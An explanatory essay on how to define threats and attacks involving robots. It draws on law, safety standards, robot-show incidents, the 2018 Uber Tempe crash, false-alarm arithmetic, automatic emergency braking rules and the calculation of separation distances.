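# What counts as a threat or attack by a robot: definitions, thresholds and false alarms

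## Hazard, threat and attack

Robots now move among people who have not been trained to deal with them, in shops, restaurants and amusement parks and on pavements. Rules for these robots, and for drones, vehicles and weapons, must specify when a machine endangers a person, when a person may treat a machine as an attacker, and when a machine may treat a person as an attacker. Engineers, lawyers and armed forces wrote their rules separately and for different purposes, so they use some of the same words with different meanings. "Threat" and "attack" cause most of the confusion.

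### What engineers, security agencies and lawyers mean

OPSS, Britain's product-safety regulator, defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm", and ISO 12100, the basic international standard for machine safety, uses the same wording. ISO 12100 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and *Definitions*, a glossary page from FEMA, the US emergency-management agency, likewise ties risk to likelihood and consequences. A robot arm that can swing across a doorway is a hazard even if hardly anyone walks through it. The size of the risk depends on how many people use the doorway and how hard the arm hits, not on anyone's intention.

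Security agencies use "threat" for danger from someone who intends harm. In its Risk Lexicon, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010) specifies that a threat, unlike a hazard, is directed at a target. It also distinguishes a threat, which has both intent and capability, from an adversary, who may want to do harm but lack the means. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly defines a threat as a person or group with "motivation, intention and capability to commit a malicious act", in a definition collected by Fraunhofer, the German research organisation. This usage doesn't really fit with the general definition of "threat" that FEMA takes from the same DHS lexicon, which covers any natural or manmade occurrence with the potential to harm and so would include a flood, even though no one intends it.

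For robots, the broad sense of "threat" works better, but limited to imminent harm. A threat is then a person or thing that the available evidence suggests is about to cause harm. A hazard can exist for years without becoming a threat. A humanoid robot falling towards a child is a threat in this sense, even though it isn't attacking anyone.

In law, an attack may count as assault or battery, but definitions of these terms differ. In American civil law, a battery is an intentional touching that harms or offends. An assault is an act meant to make someone expect such a touch immediately, so a punch that misses can be an assault, while an innocent stumble into a stranger is neither. Criminal codes vary more. Many use "assault" for the blow itself, and some accept recklessness, the conscious disregard of a serious risk, in place of intention. Under either standard, the court usually has to make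 a finding about a person's state of mind.

The law of war defines an attack by the act itself. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", so soldiers who return fire are also attacking. In its 2001 *Kordić* judgment, the Yugoslavia war-crimes tribunal said that who used force first is irrelevant to whether an unlawful attack on civilians took place, in a passage reproduced by Case Matrix Network, a legal reference service. Some lawyers have argued that a motive to harm is part of the definition of an attack, but they have found little support, according to *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a reference page from CCDCOE, a cyber-defence centre linked to NATO. An act can count as violent because of its means or its effects.

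States also disagree about which effects count. Suppose that hostile software permanently disables an enemy robot without physically damaging it. France and Germany have published positions under which that would be an attack, whereas Israel requires death, injury or physical damage. In the Lieber Institute's *The Definition of an “Attack” under the Law of Armed Conflict*, Christof Heyns, Stuart Casey-Maslen and Thomas Probert go further, arguing that under the treaties protecting hospitals and cultural property, even theft of a hospital's equipment is an attack. Their proposal does not change the definition in Article 49, but it shows how much the meaning of "attack" depends on what a rule protects.

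### Three readings of "attack"

None of these definitions applies neatly to a machine. Courts do not recognise a robot as having a state of mind, and the law treats it as property. The person who started it may be far from the blow and may only have chosen a dance from a menu. The word can still be defined in at least three ways, which lead to different conclusions about the same event.

One definition depends on the operator's intention: a robot attacks when someone uses it as a weapon. This fits the law of battery and assault, covers a deliberate kick that misses, and requires no theory of machine minds. It excludes any blow that no human chose, including one by a machine that selects its own targets, and any harm caused by a careless operator, who may deserve punishment but was not attacking anyone.

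An attack can instead be defined by the machine's goal, so that a machine attacks when its control system selects a movement because it will hit someone. The goal need not involve a wish; a thermostat has a goal in this sense. The natural test is to imagine the person absent or standing a step to the left. If the robot would still have made the same movement, it was not aiming at the person, but if the blow would have followed the person, it probably was. By this definition, a guard robot built to strike intruders can attack even while its owner is asleep. A fixed routine that an operator starts in order to hurt someone would not be an attack by the robot, which seems wrong.

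People tend to apply this second reading to cases like a video from a shop in Saratov, Russia. 新京报's *俄罗斯一机器人遭顾客推搡，俄机器人飞踢顾客被质疑为摆拍* (2026) reports that a customer offered the robot a handshake, got no response and shoved it. The robot gave a small hop and tried to kick the customer, who dodged. If the control system registered the shove and aimed a kick at its source, the kick was an attack, judged by the machine's goal. But some viewers suspected the video was staged, and a shoved humanoid may also throw out a leg to keep its balance, so the footage alone cannot show whether this was an attack.

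The effect is much easier to see. If a machine attacks a person whenever it strikes them, a video is enough evidence of an attack. Accident reporting roughly follows this approach, though it usually doesn't use the word "attack". OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) records a kick by a humanoid that was copying human movements. The entry calls the kick accidental and counts it as an incident because it hurt the engineer. That is sensible for a register of harm, but as a definition of attack it would include every collision and exclude a kick that someone dodges.

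The most workable definition combines the first two readings and drops the third. Under it, an attack is an act of force directed at a person or thing, not an accident with the same effect. Either a human operator or a control system can direct the force. Stating which one did so is useful because prosecuting an operator does not correct a controller that aims at people.

### The kick in Urumqi

On 1 June 2026, Children's Day in China, a humanoid robot gave a martial-arts show at the botanical garden's amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang. *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (星岛头条, 2026) describes a video of the show. The robot moved forward, punching and kicking, in front of a crowd of children, then spun round and kicked a boy of about six, who doubled over. The robot then stopped and backed away. The boy was not seriously hurt.

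People disagreed about whether the clip showed an attack. TVB News called it one in its headline, *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026). One commenter quoted in NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* was sure the robot "knew exactly what it was doing". Others, in East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (2026), thought the child had simply stood too close.

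Little of that argument concerned the most useful detail, which is who was operating the robot. Citing Chinese media, 自由時報's *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026) reported that the person in charge of the park was operating it at the time, and that there was no cordon. If so, whether the kick was an attack depends first on what that person saw and intended. An operator who saw the boy and triggered the kick in order to hit him used the robot to attack him. One who saw him and didn't care was reckless, and one who never noticed him made a mistake. The park responded publicly with a video of the robot wearing a note of apology, which put the blame on the robot, although no court could hold it responsible.

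The kick could also have been an attack arising from the machine's own goal, if its software had tracked the boy and aimed at him. The remote-control log and the file containing the routine would do much to settle the question. If the same kick comes at the same point in every performance, the boy happened to be standing in the path of a fixed gesture. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* lists the machine as probably a Unitree G1, a Chinese-made humanoid, and the exact cause of the kick as not established. On that evidence there is no good reason to call the kick an attack, though nobody has ruled one out.

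Other accidents at Chinese robot shows had duller explanations, which should count for something. 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) gives two. In November 2025 a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches, and the museum said that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and mishandled the controls. In February 2026 a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its preset path in a Chengdu shopping centre and knocked over an elderly spectator. The first was a human error and the second apparently a machine's, and nothing in either account suggests that anyone or anything aimed at the victim. (Humanoid makers, in an article that Mint carried, said that they knew of nobody whom one of these robots had seriously hurt. Four lost teeth make that hard to accept, unless the bar for "seriously" is high.)

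### The dance in Cupertino

The restaurant case, which reached the news in March 2026, is milder and better explained. A humanoid was dancing for diners at a branch of the Haidilao hot pot chain in Cupertino, California, when its hands began to hit a table, sending chopsticks and sauce flying. Nobody was hurt, but one employee tried to pull the robot away and couldn't. Two more joined in, and the robot kept marching in place while they held it, according to FOX LA's *'Unstoppable' dancing robot causes chaos at California restaurant*. Jacobs, in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, reports that an employee holding the robot had her phone out and was apparently searching an app for the controls.

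Haidilao denied that the robot was malfunctioning or out of control. eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* quotes the company's statement that the moves were preprogrammed and that the robot had come closer to the table than usual at a guest's request. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (Ngo, 2026) relays an employee's account from The Mercury News that someone had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance. Both explanations can be true, since a livelier dance in too small a space would produce what the video shows.

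Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying* described the robot's "sudden attack on the dining space" in the same sentence that attributed the event to human error. This wording defines an attack by its effect, and even by that definition the robot attacked only tableware. The event would be an attack in the fuller sense only if someone had moved the robot or changed its mode in order to make it hit the table or the diners, or if the controller had steered its hands towards them. The woman who filmed the dance said that the robot didn't look as if it was slapping the table on purpose. A machine playing back a fixed routine will keep moving when restrained, so the robot's persistence, though it looks like resistance, doesn't show that it was acting against anyone.

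### Who threatens whom

Much of the confusion in such cases comes from leaving the roles unstated. In *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023) write the roles as (threat, protector, protectee). The protector defends the protectee against what the protector perceives as a threat. Fighting off a mugger is (human, human, self), stepping in for a stranger is (human, human, other), and defending a bicycle is (human, human, property). The paper is mainly about (robot, human, self), in which a person uses force against a robot that seems dangerous.

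Applied loosely, the notation covers the main situations in which rules for robots apply. When a machine endangers a person, the robot is the threat, and the protector may be an attendant with a stop button or the machine's own safety system. In Urumqi almost nothing filled the protector's role, because there was no barrier and, the boy's mother complained, the staff did not react. When a person judges a machine, the person is the protector and often the protectee too, and the law of self-defence can excuse a reasonable mistake.

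A robot used for policing would also have to treat some people as threats and others as people to protect. OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026) describes humanoids for riot control and law enforcement at that year's World Robot Conference in Beijing. Zhu and colleagues leave robots as protectors to later work, but expect the legal justification to be much narrower than for humans. They also point out that a robot has no right to self-preservation because it is property. If the Saratov kick was real, it was (human, robot, self), the case with the weakest claim to justification.

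### What a sensor can measure

Each of these judgements starts from things that instruments can record. A laser scanner measures the distance to a person, successive distances give the closing speed, and force sensors register contact. Two competent engineers with the same equipment will get nearly the same numbers. But no sensor detects intention, which DHS defines as "a state of mind or desire to achieve an objective". People infer it from context, earlier conduct and gestures whose meaning they share.

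Robots mostly lack the shared gestures that people use to signal their intentions. Zhu and colleagues cite *Rowe v. United States*, in which the court held that a man who had kicked another and then stepped back had regained his right to self-defence, because stepping back is a widely understood sign of withdrawal. The Urumqi robot also stepped back after its kick, but a bystander could not tell whether this was the operator's command, the next move in the routine or a correction of balance. In a hypothetical case from Zhu and colleagues, a legged robot bumps into a person at a blind corner and sits down. Its designers meant this as a safe response, but the unexpected movement alarms the person further. This robot has very little legibility, the term researchers use for how easily an onlooker can tell from a robot's movements what it will do next.

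Intent may be easier to establish after an incident, since a robot's logs can be better evidence than a person's memory of what he meant. But the logs are no help in the half second before contact, so most rules limit distance, speed and force as proxies for danger. These proxies work fairly well for hazards but poorly for attacks. If the operator in Urumqi had aimed the kick, the distance, the speed of the foot and the force of the blow could all have been the same.

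Any rule of this kind will produce two kinds of mistake. In a false positive, or false alarm, something harmless is judged to be a threat, as when a frightened pedestrian smashes a delivery robot that was only overtaking. In a false negative, or missed threat, a real threat is judged to be harmless. The crowd in Urumqi made that mistake when it let children stand within reach of a kicking machine. How often each mistake occurs depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all judged encounters that involve a real threat. If one visitor in ten thousand means to harm a shop robot, even a detector that seldom errs will raise most of its alarms over people who meant no harm.

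## False alarms, missed threats and the choice of a threshold

Suppose that 1 in every 10,000 approaches to a shop robot is an attack, and that a detector based on distance and closing speed flags 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless approaches. In a million approaches there are 100 attacks, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless approaches. A guard who responds to all 10,098 alarms will find a real attack about 1% of the time.

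Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer without the counting. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | attack) ÷ P(evidence | harmless)

P(evidence | attack) is the probability of this evidence when the approach is an attack. Dividing it by the probability of the same evidence when the approach is harmless gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence points to an attack. For this detector the ratio is 99% ÷ 1%, or 99. The odds of an attack were 1 to 9,999 before the alarm, and multiplying them by 99 gives odds of 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101, after it.

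### How much closeness proves

The likelihood ratio for closeness alone is far below 99. Almost everyone who punches a robot comes within a metre of it, but in a busy shop perhaps half the people who want a photograph or need to get past do too. The ratio is then about 2, so a person coming within a metre raises the probability of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to about 2 in 10,000.

Coming within a metre of a robot can be much stronger evidence of an attack in a fenced yard at night than in a shop. Harmless people seldom get that close to a guard robot in the yard, and more of those who do may want to damage it. If 1 intruder in 10 is an attacker, the detector whose alarms were right 1% of the time in the shop is right 92% of the time in the yard. So a manufacturer who tests a detector in yards and sells it to shops can honestly quote an accuracy figure that is useless to the buyer.

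Nobody has good figures for how often people attack robots or robots attack people, so the base rate of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about 9% of alarms are real, and with 1 in 100,000, about 0.1% are. When attacks are rare, a tenfold error in the base rate changes this share about as much as a tenfold error in the false-alarm rate. The base-rate error is much easier to make, because engineers can measure the false-alarm rate on a test floor but not the base rate.

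### Adding a second cue

The obvious remedy is to gather more evidence. Suppose a second detector, perhaps one that looks for a raised arm, has the same error rates as the first. If the two detectors' errors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 99 × 99 = 9,801. When both detectors raise an alarm, the probability of an attack is then almost 50%.

Independence is a strong assumption. A child who runs up to hug a robot is close, moving fast and has both arms raised, so one harmless act sets off both detectors. Suppose half of the harmless approaches that trigger the distance alarm also trigger the arm alarm. The arm alarm then has a likelihood ratio of only 99% ÷ 50%, or about 2, and raises the probability of an attack from 1% to 1.9%. The table shows the results for a million approaches.

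| Evidence | Attacks flagged | Harmless approaches flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 98 | 100 | 49.5% |
| Two alarms, half the false alarms shared | 98 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Two alarms, all errors shared | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |

The correct calculation uses the probability of the second cue given the first, separately for attacks and for harmless approaches. Software that simply multiplies the ratios will report 49.5% in every row with two alarms. The most common form of this mistake is probably counting successive readings from one sensor as separate evidence. If a reflection causes one false reading in a laser scanner, it will usually make the next ten readings false too.

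A second cue is useful if it fails for different reasons than the first. A steel plate in the road may return a strong radar echo, but it does not look much like a car in a camera image. For a shop robot, asking a person what they want may be more useful than adding another distance sensor.

### When to respond

Whether a 1% chance is enough to act on depends on the action. Let p be the probability that an approach is a real threat, Cf the cost of responding to something harmless, and Cm the cost of ignoring a real threat. Responding wastes Cf with probability 1 − p, and ignoring loses Cm with probability p. Responding has the lower expected cost when

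(1 − p) × Cf < p × Cm

Rearranging gives the rule:

respond if p > Cf ÷ (Cf + Cm)

If a missed threat and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for raising an alarm is a 50% probability of a threat. If a missed threat is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 10%.

Cm is the harm that a response would prevent, minus any harm that the response does to a real attacker. If stopping prevents only half of the injuries, Cm halves and the threshold rises. If responding to a real threat would do more harm than the threat itself, Cm is negative, the formula no longer applies, and the response is not justified even when the threat is certain.

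A protective stop is a halt that a safety system orders when a measurement crosses a limit. A needless one usually wastes a few seconds. If a missed attack is a thousand times worse than that, the robot should stop whenever the probability of an attack is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. After an alarm the probability is 1%, about ten times that threshold, so the robot should stop at every alarm, even though 99 in 100 are false. It should not stop for everyone who approaches, because without an alarm the probability of an attack is about one in a million. This assumes that stopping is safe, which it may not be in fast traffic or with a heavy load in the air.

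The threshold is usually much higher for using force against a person who may be innocent. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Applied to a robot, that ratio makes Cf, the harm of a false alarm, ten times Cm, the harm of a missed attack, so the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or 91%. Someone who thinks the two harms are equally bad still needs 50%, which even two independent alarms narrowly fail to reach. A robot that used force at every alarm with about a 1% chance of being right would hit 101 harmless people for each attacker. That makes sense only if missing an attack is more than 100 times as bad as hurting an innocent person. This could be true of a mild shove that might stop a bomber, but it is hard to find such a case among the shoves and kicks that shop robots actually receive.

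The case for force is weakest when it protects only the machine. If a robot is worth $20,000 and a serious injury is valued at $1 million, the threshold for using force is 1,000,000 ÷ 1,020,000, or 98%. Even that is too low, because it ignores the injury to a real vandal. That injury is worse than a broken robot, so counting it makes Cm negative, and the robot should accept the damage.

A robot can still act at 1%. Each possible response has its own drawbacks and so its own threshold, and a robot can slow down, back away, speak or call an attendant on evidence that would never justify hitting someone.

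### The crash in Tempe

The rule allows only two choices, responding and ignoring, but a machine can also wait for better evidence. Waiting is sensible if the evidence improves faster than the chance to act disappears. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division waited for one second just before it killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had to predict a collision rather than an attack, but the calculation about false alarms is the same.

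The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the event from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the sequence of events as the car, a modified Volvo, approached the pedestrian at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Path it predicted |
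|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

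The sensors worked throughout, but each time the software changed the object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. It therefore repeatedly lost the record of her steady movement across the road over several seconds, which was strong evidence of where she was going regardless of her label. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators reported meeting such people occasionally.

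At 1.2 seconds the software recognised an emergency, defined as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. This triggered what Uber called action suppression, in which the system withheld braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

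That worry had some basis. Apart from the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. We can't tell from the records how many of those 25 followed needless braking, but they are some evidence that a sudden stop at 45 mph is more dangerous than one on a factory floor.

When the one-second delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. The design did not allow maximum braking just to make a crash less severe, so the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator, who had been streaming a video on her phone, looked up about a second before impact and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

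By rough arithmetic from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres away when the one-second delay in braking began. If it had braked at once, with deceleration building no faster than the 5 m/s³ limit, the impact speed would have fallen to between 30 and 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have been a little over 20 mph. The delay was therefore only one of the ways in which designing for a smooth ride raised the impact speed. Losing the tracking history probably mattered more, because it used up the seconds in which ordinary braking would have been enough. In a simulation Uber ran with its later software, which kept that history and allowed for people crossing anywhere, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. That result calls for some caution because Uber was testing its own software on a case it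 already knew, but it is clear how the changes would help.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It accepted that a brief suppression "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development, but criticised combining it with a design that would not brake just to soften an impact. Oddly, no alert sounded when the delay began. The design relied on the operator to deal with emergencies, and a needless beep does almost no harm, so the threshold for a beep should have been far lower than for hard braking.

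Uber later shortened the delay in stages and then removed it. It reported no increase in false alarms, which suggests that the delay had done little to prevent them. But by then the cars drove no faster than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result may not hold at 45 mph.

### Guards that people switch off

Volvo had also fitted the car in Tempe with automatic emergency braking, but the car's design disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber and Volvo explained that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. After the crash, engineers from both companies solved both problems.

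Factory workers often disable safeguards simply because they get in the way. In a survey published in 2006, HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, estimated that about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines were not in proper use because someone had tampered with them, either permanently or for particular jobs. It attributed about a quarter of machine accidents to such tampering. A door switch that halts a machine whenever the door opens can make it very slow to set up the machine, clear a jam or find a fault, and a worker can bypass the switch in seconds with a magnet or a piece of wire. Designers following ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards, therefore assess how tempting it will be to defeat a device.

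Even a false alarm that stops the machine for only a few seconds can make workers less likely to heed the next one. Suppose a sensitive guard misses 1% of real dangers while it is on, but stops the machine so often that workers switch it off for a fifth of the time. It then misses 20% + (80% × 1%), or about 21%, of all dangers. A cruder guard that workers always leave on, because it doesn't annoy them, might miss only 5%. A designer who counts only the seconds lost to false alarms, and ignores their effect on workers' behavior, will set the threshold too low.

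A designer can reduce false alarms without simply tolerating more missed dangers. Using a cue with different errors can do this with little loss of detection. A machine can also slow down at the first sign of a person and stop only if the person keeps approaching. The most common false alarm then causes only a slowdown, which disrupts work too little for people to disable the guard.

### False braking in cars

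Cars are the best large-scale example of this trade-off, because millions of them now have a detector that can brake against the driver's wishes. The US rule for these systems, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, covers both missed threats and false alarms. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires the brakes to work automatically when a collision is imminent with a vehicle ahead at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h, or with a pedestrian at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h. In the track tests, which cover narrower speed ranges, the car must not touch the target.

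Two tests check for false alarms. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two stationary dummy cars whose nearest front wheels are about 4.5 metres apart. In each test, the automatic system must not add 0.25 g or more to any deceleration from the driver's own braking, so a system that brakes mildly without need still passes.

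These are sensible tests of known weaknesses, but they are a limited check on the false-alarm rate. They take place in daylight, on a dry, even surface, with no bridge, gantry or sign overhead. Truck drivers have complained of false braking set off by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on a bend, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*. The standard does not cover heavy trucks, but cars meet shadows and guardrails too. To be 95% confident that a system brakes falsely in fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless encounters, a tester needs about 30,000 encounters in a row without a false alarm, far more than any track test includes.

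Even a low rate of false alarms matters because harmless encounters are so common. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the regulator estimated the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year. Suppose, using invented rates, that every vehicle braked hard for nothing once in 100,000 miles and that 1 in 10,000 of these false alarms injured someone. That would mean 30 million false alarms and 3,000 injuries a year, and the standard would still clearly be worth having. With ten times as many false alarms, it would cause 30,000 injuries a year and would no longer be worth having.

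Evidence on real false alarms comes mostly from complaints. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has investigated several models. It had received 1,294 complaints of needless braking in the Honda CR-V and Accord, of model years from 2017 or 2018 to 2022, when it upgraded its inquiry to a more detailed engineering analysis. Its records and the manufacturer's together listed 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. Dealers often could not reproduce the fault, or told owners that the system normally worked this way. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* opens a similar analysis of about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports. There were 475 separate reports, or about one for every 620 vehicles, and three crashes.

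By contrast, the regulator closed its inquiry into 695,000 Tesla cars on 2 July 2026 because of "low demonstrated hazard", according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports about 300 complaints when the inquiry opened in 2022, then 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, after Tesla had updated its software. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) explains that the cars were slowing by 10 to 20 mph on clear roads while cruise control or a driver-assistance system was on, and that they stayed in their lanes. The emergency brakes were not at fault.

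Complaints about phantom braking rose after Tesla dropped radar in 2021 and relied on cameras alone. Radar and cameras make different errors, so removing radar would be expected to cause more false alarms. But complaints also rose after news of a recall for phantom braking, and publicity leads people to report incidents they would otherwise ignore. Complaint counts are a poor measure of the false-alarm rate because they are affected by publicity and leave out drivers who never complain.

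Mistakes are more dangerous in heavy vehicles. An inquiry into some Freightliner trucks, open since May 2023, rests on only 18 complaints, but in some of them the truck came to a complete stop in its lane with nothing ahead. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a driver whose truck jackknifed on a snowy Michigan highway after the brakes came on falsely. This is one anecdote, in a magazine whose readers mostly oppose the mandate, but it illustrates how a false alarm that would be a nuisance in a car can be catastrophic in a truck, so one threshold will not suit both.

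Carmakers have fought the standard for light vehicles since NHTSA issued it in May 2024. Their trade association petitioned for changes, and its president predicted that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". That November, the agency clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in one pedestrian test but refused the other requests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The association sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month.

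On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Its *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes a proposal that is open for comment, although the headline and some news reports present the change as already made. The 2029 date stands until the agency adopts the proposal. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a statement from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, that called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

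The agency's main reason for the delay is missed threats. In preliminary tests, cars of model year 2025 did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. But the agency has also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops. It is right to ask about both, because a carmaker can pass a no-contact test in the dark by making the system brake on weaker evidence, which causes more false alarms. Drivers would have little remedy, since the standard forbids manufacturers from giving them a control that disables the system, with narrow exceptions such as police vehicles and towing. This ban prevents the kind of tampering that German insurers found in factories, but it also makes the false-alarm rate more important.

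### Putting the costs on one scale

Many people will object to the cost rule. A few lost seconds and a broken jaw have no common unit, and a formula that contains both implies that enough lost seconds could outweigh the jaw. The harms also fall on different people. When a guard robot hits a harmless customer, he is injured for the sake of everyone else's protection, and he might reasonably refuse to accept that the overall benefit justifies his injury. Worse, the same people may be harmed repeatedly. A detector tuned to ordinary walking will probably raise more false alarms over someone who uses crutches or moves with sudden jerks, and an average hides this difference.

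The usual reply is that choosing a threshold already involves weighing the two errors against each other, even if the designer refuses to do so explicitly. Any threshold t has the same effect as setting Cf ÷ Cm at t ÷ (1 − t). Programming a robot to use force when the probability of an attack is 20% means treating a missed attack as four times as bad as a blow to an innocent person, even if nobody in the company discussed it. Uber's one-second delay and braking limits traded pedestrians' safety against smoothness, although Uber never assigned a value to a pedestrian's life. The comparison seldom has to be exact. Stopping a robot on a 1% alarm is justified if an attack is more than about 100 times as bad as a short pause, and people with very different values can agree that it is.

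Setting the threshold by weighing false alarms against missed threats seems right for stops but only partly right for force. Every threshold implies a relative weight for the two errors, but that weight need not be the reason for choosing it. A legislature may forbid machines to hit people on suspicion because it thinks nobody should suffer violence on a guess, whatever the total harm. That position is coherent, and designers can still weigh the two errors when choosing among the responses the law leaves open, such as stopping, retreating, warning and calling for help. Differences in error rates between groups need a separate limit. A buyer could set a maximum false-alarm rate for wheelchair users, children and other groups as well as for the average visitor, and accept that the manufacturer will then have to build a better detector or miss more threats.

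## Distance limits between people and machines

A robot that stops whenever someone comes too close does not need to estimate how likely that person is to attack it. Factories have used this method, called speed and separation monitoring, for years. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows as that distance shrinks and stops before reaching them. Engineers calculate the minimum distance with a simple sum, and Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, has proposed a similar calculation for self-driving cars.

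In a typical installation, a laser scanner watches an outer warning field and an inner protective field. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simple way to set the robot's speed using these fields. The robot runs at full speed while the warning field is empty and stops when someone enters the protective field. In between, its speed is proportional to the person's distance from the protective field. If the warning field begins 2.2 metres from the robot and the protective field begins 1.2 metres from it, the robot runs at half speed when a person is 1.7 metres away.

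### The separation distance, term by term

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, gives the separation distance S as

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r is the robot's speed towards the person, T_r is the time the robot takes to react and T_s is the time it then takes to stop. The table has an explanation of each term and a worked example in which a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot arm moving at 1.0 m/s. The arm reacts in 0.1 seconds and then stops in 0.3 seconds.

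| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_h × (T_r + T_s) | The person's travel while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| v_r × T_r | The robot's travel before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| S_s | The robot's travel while braking | Measured | 0.15 |
| C | Reach allowance: how far a hand or arm can get past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it | Depends on the sensor | 0.20 |
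| Z_d + Z_r | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | Depends on the equipment | 0.10 |
| S | Separation distance | Sum | 1.19 |

*Safe physical HRI* (2019) explains that the distance limit applies to every person in the workspace and every moving part of the robot that could hurt someone.

The person's own walking accounts for more than half of the 1.19 metres, so a slower reaction adds a lot of distance. Another 0.1 seconds of reaction time would add 0.26 metres. Slowing the robot reduces the distance because the robot stops sooner. With the same braking rate, the arm needs 2.22 metres at 2 m/s but only 0.79 metres at 0.5 m/s. It needs at least 0.46 metres at any speed, because the person keeps walking while the robot reacts, and the allowances for reach and error stay the same.

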